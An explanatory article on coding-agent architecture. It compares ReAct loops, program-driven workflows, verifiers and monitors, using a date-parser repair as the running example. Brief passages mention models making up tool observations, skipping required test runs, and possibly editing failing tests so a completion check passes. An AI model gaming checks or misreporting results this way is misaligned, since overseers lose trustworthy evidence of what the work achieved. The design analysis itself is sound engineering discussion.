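# Where to place the language model in a coding agent: as agent, as component or as environment

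## Where a language model can sit in a coding agent

A coding agent is software that carries out a programming task given in ordinary language, such as "make this test pass", by reading files, editing code and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Every coding agent combines a large language model with ordinary software, such as loops, test runners, compilers and permission checks. The model may write something different each time it gets the same input, while programmers have fixed the behaviour of the ordinary software in advance.

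Designers disagree about how to divide the work between the model and the surrounding software. Some let the model direct the whole job and keep the software minimal. Others write a program that sets the order of the steps and calls the model only to fill in pieces, or they focus on strictly checking the result or each action. The choice affects how often the agent succeeds and what designers can prove about it before it runs.

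### What happens in a model call

A language model, or simply a model, takes in text and produces new text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The surrounding software assembles the input text, called the prompt, and converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, the software draws one, and these two steps repeat until the output is complete. This process is called sampling. The software then converts the new tokens back into text. Because each token is drawn at random according to its probability, two calls with the same prompt can return different code.

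A model call only produces text and does not open files or run commands. When Codex lists a directory, the model produces a short structured text that requests the command `ls`, and Codex, an ordinary program, runs it.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so the caller sends the full conversation every time. A developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic is also testing a feature called message threads, in which its servers store the conversation and the caller sends only the new messages, but the record is still outside the model.

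### What the harness adds

The harness, which some writers call the scaffold, is all the ordinary software around the model, and its core is a loop. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each response from the model is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. A tool is an operation that the harness can perform. If the response is a request, Codex performs the operation, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains a message and no request. A single turn can take hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, so later calls to the model include only what the harness has kept.

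The loop can be very small. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines: a `while` loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because each system's developers measured their own results, with different models and on different dates.

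Larger harnesses add stored state, tests, permission checks and a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and processes a command can reach. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components, separating sequencing, verification, permissions and sandboxing because each can fail while the others work. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a shorter test that requires a loop, tools, active management of what enters the prompt, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, which rules out a system that only tells its model to be careful.

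Changing the harness can substantially change results even when the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is a difference between one solved task and six, and nobody equalised the computing budgets. They also cite firmer evidence from a controlled comparison on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Because the changes were tested together, we can't tell which of them caused the improvement.

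### Three decisions that designs bundle together

During a run, something has to decide what happens next, whether a piece of work is acceptable, and whether an action may take effect. A designer can give each of these decisions separately to the model or to a program, although products usually settle all three at once, which makes them look like a single choice about how much to trust the model.

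A language model can decide a coding agent's control flow, which is the order of steps, the branches, the retries and when to stop. In Codex, the model does this by picking each tool call. In Agentless, a research system, a fixed pipeline finds the fault, generates repairs and then ranks them, so the model does not determine the order. Anthropic calls systems like Codex agents and systems like Agentless workflows. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares 13 open-source coding agents and finds designs all along the range between the two, with seven built mainly around a loop in which the model alternates reasoning and action. Even in these designs, a program may control some of the flow. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, lets its model choose the steps but stops it after five identical tool calls in a row.

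**Whether an artifact is accepted.** An artifact is something the model produces that can be checked, such as a patch, a test file or a proof. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding when validation runs and when execution may stop among the harness's functions. In practice, the harness often just carries out the model's decision to stop. In six of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, a run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools, so the model's closing message also serves as acceptance. Hermes, another of the eleven, restricts this. If the model tries to finish after changing code files without fresh evidence of a check, the harness treats its final answer as another step and continues the run. Aider runs a linter, which looks for errors without executing the code, and can also run tests. It sends any failures back to the model, by default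 at most three times, after which the run can end with failures remaining. A designer can also have a second model call review the first and decide whether to accept its work, but that decision still depends on sampled text.

A program, a person or the model can decide whether to allow actions that change something outside the model, such as editing a file, running a command or sending code to a shared server. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists checks that a harness can run before an action goes ahead: whether the tool exists, whether its arguments are valid, whether the user must approve, and whether the file path is inside the project. Claude Code has rules that allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. Codex combines fixed rules and a sandbox with a model that reviews requests for approval, so a program and a model share the decision. Mini-SWE-Agent runs commands without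 reviewing them, within its cost and step limits, so the model decides by default.

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A line in it such as "never push to the main branch" is text in the prompt, so it may change what the model does but cannot enforce the rule. Gertler and colleagues class such text as guidance and hold that a mandatory check needs a mechanism outside the model's discretion. Codex has both. Its prompt describes the sandbox, and the sandbox blocks disallowed actions. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also cannot replace permissions, because a process that stays inside its allowed folder can still delete everything in that folder.

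### Sound and complete verifiers

A program acts as a verifier when it accepts or rejects an artifact by checking it against a specification, which states what the artifact must do. The specification can be written as prose, tests, types or logic. A verifier can err by accepting an artifact that violates the specification or by rejecting one that meets it. It is called sound if it never makes the first error and complete if it never makes the second.

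A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an artifact that violates the specification. Suppose the specification requires a function to read every valid day/month/year date correctly. A verifier that accepts only exact copies of one function already proved correct is sound, but it is nearly useless because it rejects every other correct function.

A verifier is *complete* if it never rejects an artifact that satisfies the specification. Checking the function's answer for one date against the correct answer is complete, because every correct function passes. It is far from sound, because a function that returns that answer for every input also passes.

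Occasionally a verifier can be both sound and complete. For example, a program can test a date function on all 73,049 dates from 1900 to 2099, which shows whether the function is correct for those years if its output depends only on its input. Most software has too many possible inputs to test this way. Soundness and completeness are also relative to the specification as written, so even a verifier with both properties will accept a function that meets a mistaken specification.

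### Agent and environment in the textbooks

"Coding agent" refers to the whole product, but two standard textbooks use "agent" for the part that chooses actions. One is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's introduction to reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it, including anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors are therefore part of its environment. The boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes.

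In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. They distinguish this mathematical agent function from the agent program that implements it on a real machine. They offer the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

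Both definitions leave open where a language model belongs. If the model chooses the actions, it is natural to count it as the agent, or as the main part of one, with the repository and tools as its environment. A designer can also treat a controlling program as the agent and the model as part of its environment, as Thompson (2025) does in *Managing the Stochastic*.

### A date parser to repair

A small job is enough to compare the designs. A project contains a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into a date. The documentation specifies day-first dates, so "03/04/2026" means 3 April, but the function returns 4 March. One test covers this case and fails; the other tests pass. A user asks a coding agent to fix the function and open a pull request, which is a proposal, visible to the project's other developers, to merge a change into the shared code.

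The job has these steps:

1. Read the request and run the failing test to see the error.
2. Find the code that causes it, and the documentation that states the intended format.
3. Write a patch.
4. Run the failing test again, then all the others.
5. If anything fails, revise the patch and return to step 4.
6. Declare the repair finished.
7. Commit the patch to a new branch, push the branch to the shared server and open the pull request.

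Control flow must be decided after every step, most visibly at step 5, where the choice is between trying again and giving up. Acceptance is decided at step 6. Permission matters whenever the system edits a file or runs a command, and most of all at step 7, where the effects reach beyond the user's machine. Step 7 is risky even when the patch is good, because the patch can go to the wrong branch. Designs differ in who decides the next step, who declares the work finished and what could go wrong.

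### Five arrangements

The table below uses two more terms. A guard is a deterministic check that must pass before a workflow moves to its next step. A monitor is a program that examines each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it.

Some arrangements fix only one or two of the three decisions and leave the rest to the designer, so one system can combine several of them. For the date parser, a program could fix the order of the seven steps, let the model work freely inside step 3, and put a monitor in front of step 7. Existing systems also mix control structures. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents he studied layer more than one kind of loop, such as a model-directed loop inside a larger cycle of generating, testing and repairing. The rows describe each arrangement on its own.

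| Arrangement | What happens next? | Is the artifact accepted? | May the action take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses every step | The model decides | The model decides, by ending its turn | Left open: permission rules, a sandbox or no check |
| A program chooses the steps and calls the model | The program decides | The program decides, by a test or a further model call that its author placed there | The program decides, unless a step gives the model tools of its own |
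| The model is treated as part of the environment | A deterministic workflow decides | A guard decides at each step | The workflow decides; the model only returns text |
| The model proposes and a sound verifier accepts or rejects | Usually a program, which returns rejected work to the model | The verifier decides | Left open, though a designer can hold back every action until the verifier accepts |
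| The model acts through a monitor that can refuse | Usually the model | Left open: the model, tests or a person | The monitor decides |

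## The model chooses every step

In the first arrangement, the model picks each step and decides when to stop, and the harness carries out its requests. The usual design is the ReAct loop (from "reason" and "act"), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, names an action, and gets the result back before it continues.

### The ReAct loop step by step

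The loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    response = model(history)
    if response requests no tool:
        return response
    result = run_tool(response.request)
    history = history + response + result
return "step limit reached"
```

Apart from the step limit, this is the same loop Codex runs. The model decides which tool to use next and whether the job is finished, and the programmer sets only the maximum number of steps.

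*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the complete 18-line loop of Ark, a small coding agent that Valente built for research and teaching. The model stops by calling a tool, `finish`, with its proposed patch as the input. Ark sends the model only the last four steps of the history, plus a summary of which files it has read, what it has searched for and whether it has run the tests. The model has to choose the next step from that.

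The date parser shows what the loop makes possible. Suppose the project has a complication that the user did not mention: another file, `import_orders.py`, uses `parse_date` to read order files from an American supplier, which put the month first. A run could go like this:

| Call | The model requests | The harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | Expected 3 April, got 4 March |
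| 2 | Search the project for `parse_date` | Definition in `dates.py`, one use in `import_orders.py` |
| 3 | Read `dates.py` and the documentation | The code reads the month first; the documentation specifies the day first |
| 4 | Edit `dates.py` to read the day first | Edit saved |
| 5 | Run the failing test again | Pass |
| 6 | Run all the tests | One failure, in the tests for `import_orders.py` |
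| 7 | Read `import_orders.py` | The supplier's files put the month first |
| 8 | Edit `import_orders.py` to parse those dates with their own format | Edit saved |
| 9 | Run all the tests | All pass |
| 10 | Commit to a new branch, push it and open a pull request | Link to the pull request |
| 11 | No tool, only a message describing the repair | Nothing; the run ends |

The model chose calls 7 and 8 because of the failure in call 6; nobody had planned them in advance. Call 6 was also the model's choice. It could have opened the pull request right after call 5, and the harness would have carried out that request too.

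### The loop in existing agents

Rombaut compared his 13 open-source agents along 12 dimensions, in three groups: how the agent decides what to do next, how it interacts with code and tools, and how it manages resources such as history and memory. For the first group he identified five basic loop patterns, which he calls primitives:

- **ReAct** is the loop above.
- **Generate-test-repair** has the harness run checks after an edit and send any failures back to the model.
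- **Plan-execute** separates writing a plan from carrying it out.
- **Multi-attempt retry** starts the whole job again, sometimes with a different model, and may then pick the best attempt.
- **Tree search** tries several alternative actions from the same point and compares where they lead.

Rombaut classifies the shape of an agent's loop separately from what drives it. In nine of the 13 agents, the model selects the tools and directs the exploration. Seven of these are built mainly around a ReAct loop: SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mini-SWE-Agent, Cline and OpenCode. The other two, DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools, use tree search. Moatless Tools can run the same single-step component in either a plain loop or a tree search without changing the component's code.

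The other four agents leave some choices to the user or a program. Aider's user chooses the files, and its model has no tools to call. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, a program sets the order of the stages. Prometheus is a hybrid in which a program decides when to move between stages and the model picks tools within each one.

In some agents the model controls more than the next tool call. Codex gives its model tools to start other agents (up to a depth limit), send them input and close them. Cline gives its model a tool to request a summary of its own history when the history gets long.

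Even so, the arrangement rarely appears alone, because most of the 13 agents combine several primitives. Rombaut says Agentless and Mini-SWE-Agent come closest to using a single pattern, and of the two, only Mini-SWE-Agent uses ReAct. Based on his reading of the code, he suggests that designers add retry, test or planning layers because a single feedback loop cannot handle some failures. He ran no benchmarks, so his study shows how common each design is, but not which works best.

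Valente used three of the same dimensions to compare Ark's control structure with those of Codex and OpenCode. All three agents run a sequential ReAct loop, implemented as a `while` loop, in which the model chooses the next tool. However, he copied the entries for Codex and OpenCode from Rombaut, so the comparison adds Ark to the count but does not independently confirm the other two.

He didn't compare performance either, since he ran only Ark. Using gpt-5.4-mini, it solved eight of ten small Python tasks, with one run per task and an average of about seven tool calls. Both incorrect patches passed the tests the agent could see but failed hidden tests. One raised the wrong type of error when a customer record had no identifier, and the other renamed a function but left a module that still used the old name.

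In six of the ten runs, the model called its tools in the same order: it listed the files, read some of them, submitted a patch, applied it and ran the tests. For tasks this small, a programmer could have set that order in advance. Letting the model choose matters more when the work is less predictable.

### Why designers let the model decide

The usual definitions of "workflow" and "agent" come from Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, predefined code paths direct the models and tools, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. The guide recommends the simplest design that works. It favours workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write a fixed path.

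Software repair often fits the second description. The number of files to change, and the change each needs, depend on the task. In the date-parser run, the second file became relevant only after the first repair broke its test. A fixed program could include a step for handling failures, but its author would have to decide beforehand what that step may read and edit. If the step could edit only `dates.py`, the model could not repair the importer, but if the step could read and edit everything, it would be a small ReAct loop inside the program.

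The loop also lets the model correct its own mistakes. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents as brute-force tools for finding solutions. Willison recommends them for problems with a clear test of success that need a lot of trial and error, such as finding out why a test fails or which database index speeds up a slow query. A model that gets an unfamiliar command wrong receives the error message and can usually correct the command. Willison adds that a good test suite greatly increases the value of these tools. Without one, the model gets much less feedback.

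Another argument is that developers now train models for this kind of work, so a loop of tool calls is already a familiar format. Rombaut cites research on training models to call tools, and he found a sign of such training in Codex. When Codex shortens the history in the middle of a run, it puts the initial context back in the position used in the model's training. This shows that OpenAI fits the harness to the model, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would do under a different control structure. Valente's experience with Ark also suggests that a ReAct loop depends heavily on the model's ability to use it. The two open-weight Qwen models he tried first had trouble following Ark's response format and writing usable patches, and gpt-5.4-mini was more reliable at both.

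Finally, the design needs little orchestration code. The developer does not have to anticipate every branch, and can switch to a better model without rewriting the order of the steps. But this reduces only the control-flow code. Ark has 1,471 lines of code, and its largest file, at 346 lines, repairs and validates patches. Valente concludes that most of a coding agent's complexity lies in such supporting parts, and a program that chose the steps itself would need many of them too.

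OpenAI and Anthropic both use this loop in their current coding products. In January 2026, Bolin placed the agent loop "at the heart of every AI agent". Anthropic now defines an agent as an application that completes a task by planning its own steps and calling tools, and it offers developers the loop that runs Claude Code as a library called the Agent SDK. OpenAI's library, the Agents SDK, lets developers choose how to set the order of steps. According to *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on Hugging Face, they can write the order in code or let the model decide it, and many real systems do some of each.

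### A rule in the prompt is a request

The main objection to this arrangement is that every control decision is sampled from the model. Even if the prompt for the date parser includes the line "run all the tests before finishing", the model may skip call 6. The pseudocode has no step that checks whether the tests ran, so the run would still end normally.

Ark gives examples of models breaking such rules. Its prompt tells the model never to write an "observation", the ReAct term for a tool's output. The harness supplies that text, and a model that writes it is making up a result. Valente reports that models sometimes wrote observations anyway, or left out the action they were supposed to name. He therefore had the harness check the format of every response. The harness asks for one correction if a response is malformed, and ends the run if the correction is malformed too.

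He handled another fault differently, by changing the prompt. The model occasionally submitted patches for files it had never read, so he added a line telling it to read every file before changing it. Partly through additions like this one, the prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 during the project. He doesn't report how often the model broke the rule before or after the change. A program could also enforce this rule, because Ark already records which files the model has read.

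A rule can also drop out of the prompt during a long run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when the harness replaces old messages with a summary. It recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a project file that the harness includes in every request. Even then, the model can fail to follow them.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a run takes 20 control decisions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. This calculation is too pessimistic for mistakes that the model notices and repairs, as it did after call 6. It does apply to mistakes that produce no error message, such as skipping the full test suite, which makes the run look exactly like a successful one.

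Studies of recorded runs give some idea of how such errors relate to failure. Rombaut cites Bouzenia and Pradel, who examined three software-engineering agents and found that the action did not match the model's stated reasoning in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches correlated strongly with failure, and in failed runs the agents tended to repeat similar actions without adapting. He also cites Majgaonkar and colleagues, who found that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Neither result proves that model control caused the failures. Hard tasks could produce both longer runs and more errors, and some of the agents in these studies have stages that a program controls.

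### Rules the harness can enforce

The model can keep choosing the steps while the harness limits the number of steps, the available tools and when a run may end.

**Step limits.** Ark stops with an error when it reaches its maximum number of iterations. Anthropic's Agent SDK can limit the number of turns that use tools and the money spent, although neither limit is on by default. Anthropic illustrates the turn limit with a job much like the date parser, in which the model runs the failing tests, reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests. A limit of two turns would stop the run before the edit. The limit guarantees that the run ends, and the SDK reports a run stopped this way as an error, so other software can tell it apart from a finished job.

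**Tool sets.** The model can only use the tools that the harness provides. Ark has five, and its file tools work only inside a temporary copy of the project. Its test tool always runs `pytest`, so the model cannot choose an easier command. Restrictions like these are much less effective once the model has a general shell. Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a shell, which is enough to read, search, edit and run code, so removing a separate editing tool does not prevent edits if the model still has a shell. The harness then needs permission checks on individual commands.

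**A required final test run.** Claude Code supports hooks, which are actions that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic recommends them for actions that must always happen, whatever the model chooses. One type, the Stop hook, runs when the model is about to finish. *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, an independent guide to Claude Code, describes its most common use: the hook runs the tests, and if any fail, it blocks the stop and returns the output to the model. In the pseudocode, the two lines that end the run become:

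```
    if response requests no tool:
        result = run_all_tests()
        if result is a pass:
            return response
        history = history + response + result
        continue
```

The model still chooses every step before this check, but a program now accepts or rejects the work. A run can't end as a success while the tests are failing. If the model never gets them to pass, the run continues until it reaches a step limit, so a designer who adds this check should set one. The check can't catch faults that the tests miss, and both of Ark's faulty patches passed the visible tests. A model that can edit the test files could also get past the check by changing a failing test so that it passes.

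Some rules, such as "make the smallest reasonable change", are hard to turn into a program. For these, Anthropic offers hooks that ask a Claude model to judge whether the rule is met. The harness then guarantees that the review takes place, but not that its verdict is right.

The timing of a check also matters. In the date-parser run, the model opens the pull request in call 10 and stops in call 11, so a Stop hook would find a failing test only after the other developers could already see the patch. To prevent this, the harness has to run the tests before the push. Claude Code allows this through a different hook, which runs before each tool call. Alternatively, the designer can give the model no way to push and have a program open the pull request once the tests pass. The model then controls every step of the job except step 7.

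## A program chooses the steps and calls the model

A program that opens the pull request can also run the other steps. It then contains the loops and branches, and calls the model only where a step needs something that ordinary code can't supply, such as a patch. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should work this way whenever the job has a known structure. The title refers to the model's role as a component that the program calls like any other function.

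### Loops in the program, judgement in the model

Qi and colleagues class looping, branching, ordering steps and handling errors as deterministic work, because these are right only if they run exactly as specified. They class summarising a text, writing code and judging a result as probabilistic work, where more than one output would do. A ReAct loop gives both kinds of work to the model. They call this a category error and argue that a stronger model would make wrong control decisions rarer but not eliminate them, so the errors would still add up over a long run.

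Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model in charge decides after every page what to do next, so it may fetch page 1 twice, leave out page 5 or stop too early. (These errors appear in a diagram as an illustration, with no count of how often real models make them.) With a program in charge, the job is a short loop:

```
summaries = []
for url in eight_urls:
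    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page", fetch(url)))
report = model("Write a report", summaries)
```

The program requests every page exactly once, whatever the model returns. This guarantees only the number and order of the calls. A summary can still be wrong, and the report can still leave out page 5.

Many jobs need choices that nobody can make in advance, so the program can ask the model which stage to run next and branch on the answer. The model can pick only from stages that the program's author has written. For an open-ended task, such as exploring code for security problems, the program can run a loop in which the model chooses each step and the program sets the maximum number of steps and the checks for stopping. A stage can also make model calls, so the full sequence of calls is determined only during the run.

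With the branch, the control flow still depends on an answer sampled from the model. Qi and colleagues criticise designs that only force the model's next action into a fixed format, because a well-formed answer can be wrong. The model can also give a well-formed but wrong answer when asked which stage comes next. The branch limits a wrong answer to stages the programmer foresaw, which is useful if each of those stages is safe to enter at the wrong time.

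They also accept that letting the model choose the steps may work better for tasks with no known structure, such as brainstorming or open-ended research.

### The date parser with a program in charge

For the date parser, the program could look like this:

```
error = run_test(failing_test)
files = model("Which files matter?", error, search("parse_date"))
repeat up to 3 times:
    apply(model("Write a patch", error, read(files)))
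    error = run_all_tests()
    if error is empty:
        push_branch()
        open_pull_request(model("Describe the change"))
        return "done"
    stage = model("Which stage next?", error,
                  ["revise", "find callers", "give up"])
    if stage is "find callers":
        files = files + search_for_callers()
    if stage is "give up":
        return "needs a person"
return "needs a person"
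```

A run might then go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program runs the failing test | Expected 3 April, got 4 March |
| 2 | The model selects files from the search results | `dates.py` and the documentation |
| 3 | The model writes a patch | `dates.py` reads the day first |
| 4 | The program runs all the tests | One failure, in the tests for `import_orders.py` |
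| 5 | The model answers "which stage next?" | "find callers" |
| 6 | The program searches for callers | `import_orders.py` joins the list of files |
| 7 | The model writes a second patch | The supplier's dates get their own format |
| 8 | The program runs all the tests | All pass |
| 9 | The program pushes the branch and opens the pull request, with a description from the model | Link to the pull request |

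This run takes five model calls, compared with eleven in the ReAct run. The model cannot skip the full test run or open the pull request before the tests pass. Developers can also write many of the rules they now put in prompts as code. Qi and colleagues list rules from one of their own agents, such as "run the linter before any commit", and report that models tend to forget procedural rules like this one first.

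However, the run succeeded only because the program's author had included a "find callers" branch. Without it, the model would have had only `dates.py` and the documentation to work from, and after three attempts the program would have handed the unfinished job to a person.

### What each call reads

In a ReAct loop, the model relies on the growing history to work out how much of the job is done. When a program chooses the steps, its variables and position in the code record this, so each model call can receive much less context.

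*LLM-as-Code* manages context in a way that resembles how ordinary functions use memory. The prompt for a running call contains everything in the chain of functions that led to it, but only a short summary of any call that has finished. In the paper's example, function A calls function B, which calls the model for task C. While C runs, its prompt holds A, B and C in full. When C returns, the program replaces C's prompts and intermediate work in the context with a one-line summary. The prompt for the next task, D, holds A and B in full and that one line about C. (The paper places D directly under A, yet includes all of B. Applied strictly, the rule would have reduced B to a summary too once B had returned.) The harness stores the complete record for debugging, but no model call reads all of it.

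A worked example gives an idea of the saving. Suppose a job has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. In one flat log, the first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. Together the calls read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens.

The program could instead divide the job into ten stages of five calls. Suppose the context for the whole job, the context for the stage and the current call take 2,000 tokens each, and every summary takes 100. The last call would read those 6,000 tokens plus 13 summaries, one for each of the four earlier calls in its stage and one for each of the nine finished stages, for a total of 7,300 tokens. All 50 calls together would read 332,500 tokens, about 13% of the flat total.

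Qi and colleagues describe prompt length as depending on the depth of the tree, not the number of steps. This is true of the full text, but summaries still accumulate. A single function that called the model 5,000 times would end with almost 500,000 tokens of summaries, unless its author grouped the calls or dropped old entries.

Caching can remove most of the flat log's extra cost. Each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, and model providers commonly store that processed text and charge less to reuse it. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the flat log costs the same as 345,000 uncached tokens, which is nearly what the tree costs without caching. The harness can also summarise the log when it gets long, as Codex does.

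Caching lowers the price, but the model still has to process 100,000 tokens, and the paper cites research in which models reason less well and miss more as their input grows. Summarising shortens the input but may remove a detail that a later step needs. The tree can lose details too. If one call reads `import_orders.py` and returns only "one other file uses `parse_date`", the input to the call that writes the patch won't show that the supplier puts the month first. But with the tree, the program's author chooses where information is dropped and can require that function to return each caller together with the date format it expects. A summary made in the middle of a flat log has no such specification of what to keep.

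### The result on OSWorld

The paper supports its argument with a result from an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps, it scored 86.8%. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps, and its best score was 80.4% when Qi and colleagues checked it in June 2026.

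These totals cover different tasks. The agent ran on three of the benchmark's domains, and no weighting of those three gives both the agent's 86.8 and the leaderboard entry's 72.1. Comparing by domain is fairer. The agent scored 93.5% against 78.5% on Chrome tasks, 80.0% against 60.2% on tasks that span several applications, and 100% against 91.7% on operating-system tasks. A lead of 8 to 20 points is large, particularly with fewer steps, but step limits are comparable only if a step is the same amount of work in both systems.

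The cause of the lead is less clear, because the baselines come from the leaderboard and the two systems differ in their tools and prompts as well as their control flow. Isolating the effect of control flow would require running the same tools and prompts twice, once with the program choosing the steps and once with the model. The result also concerns computer use, not coding, and desktop tasks often follow steps that a programmer can write down.

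### The model writes the program beforehand

The model can also write the controlling program. In *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026), the model first writes a complete workflow for the task, ordinary code runs it, and the model then interprets the results. If a check finds that the workflow went wrong, the model may repair it once, so a task takes at most three model calls. In Enabe's tests, this design outperformed ReAct in 16 of the 24 combinations of six benchmarks and four models. ReAct was still better for tasks that needed a lot of adaptation along the way.

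Qi and colleagues object to plans of this kind because the model samples the plan too, and code executes a bad plan as exactly as a good one. The objection is much weaker when someone can check the program before it runs and then use it many times.

Suppose the maintainers of the date project decide that every call to `parse_date` must say "day first" explicitly, and 500 files contain such calls. A model could edit the files one by one. If 1% of the edits go wrong, about five files will be faulty, possibly each in a different way, and a reviewer has to read all 500 changes to find them. Or the model could write one script that finds each call and adds the missing argument. The reviewer reads the script once, tries it on a few files and runs it on the rest. The script makes the same edit to the same file every time, without calling the model again.

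A fault in the script will affect every file with the same pattern, so it is easier to notice in a trial but does more damage if nobody catches it. The script should also list the files it cannot handle, such as those that use `parse_date` under another name. The maintainers can then send only those files to a model or a person.

*Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) turns this preference into a general rule that a model should not process data itself if it can write a script to do so. When the format of a data feed changes, the paper's reference design repairs the program that reads the feed. The model writes new parsing code, and an ordinary program tests it in a sandbox and allows a limited number of retries, such as three. Code that passes becomes a pull request. If the retries run out, the program stops and refers the case to a person. One check still depends on the model, which compares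 the parsed data with the documentation and answers pass or fail.

The testing matters because a first draft often fails. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had five models write programs that steer a robot around obstacles on a map. On the first attempt, the best model passed the full test suite in three of five runs, and two of the others never passed. When the models received the test failures and tried again, all five passed in every run, needing at most five to 15 rounds, depending on the model. The finished program steers the robot without a model. However, the same tests guided the repairs and determined when they were finished, so passing them is weak evidence that the programs work on maps outside the suite.

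*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a program instead of the model to choose moves in video games. The model writes the program, a Python function that turns the positions and speeds of objects on the screen into a move. After each round, the model reads the record of play and revises the function, for up to 20 rounds. In Pong, an early version steered the paddle towards the ball's current position and scored −8. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five ticks later and scored +18. A model that chose every move in a ReAct loop scored −17 and took 1.29 seconds per move, while the finished function took about 11 microseconds.

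Revisions often made the function worse. In 72% of the 360 Atari rounds, the score was below the best one so far in the same run, so Ahmed and colleagues kept only the best version. They also changed the physics of another game, Flappy Bird, after the model had finished. The functions still worked with stronger gravity and narrower gaps, and for some other changes, refitting their numerical constants without the model was enough. The functions failed under reversed gravity, which required a different program. Any controller written in advance has this limit, and is likely to reach it quickly in a software repair that needs an unforeseen step.

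### Bellman language models

A controller can also call the model only in situations the controller does not cover. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) call a model used this way a Bellman language model. The name comes from Richard Bellman, whose equation gives the best move in each state of a decision problem.

Vatsa and Eiers tested it mainly on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with faults on their phones. The wording of these conversations always differs, but the agent's next move depends on four facts: what kind of problem it is, whether it is fixed, what is blocking a fix, and which check comes next. They extracted these facts with simple rules. Across 1,721 conversations they found only 69 combinations, or states, and the last 179 conversations added no new ones.

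They then calculate the best move for each state. Their simplified example has eight past customers and three possible faults. Roaming was off for six customers, airplane mode was on for four, and the network setting was wrong for four. Asking about travel reveals the roaming fault and takes one turn of the conversation. Checking airplane mode also takes one turn, and checking the network setting takes two. The chance of finding a fault per turn is therefore 0.75 for roaming, 0.5 for airplane mode and 0.25 for the network setting. Checking in that order would have taken 21 turns across the eight customers, and the other five orders would have taken 22 to 30.

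During a real conversation, the controller sends the next check or account lookup itself. If a customer writes something that no rule can read, the whole conversation goes to the model for that turn. On one set of 114 tasks, with Qwen3.8-27B (a fairly small open model) and Claude Opus 5.5, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
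| Qwen, with the checks and procedures in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen, with the exact wording of every message as well | 99 | 19.4 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller, with Qwen for the remaining turns | 102 | 4.9 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller, with Opus for the remaining turns | 113 | 0.61 |

With instructions in the prompt, Qwen came close to the controller's success rate but used about four times as many calls. For Opus, which already solved nearly every task, the controller mostly saved money and time. The optimised order of checks contributed little, since the controller with Qwen still solved 97 tasks when the order was random. The controller helped because it made every relevant check and avoided Qwen's usual mistake of passing the customer to a human too early. Language models played the customers, and real customers may be less predictable.

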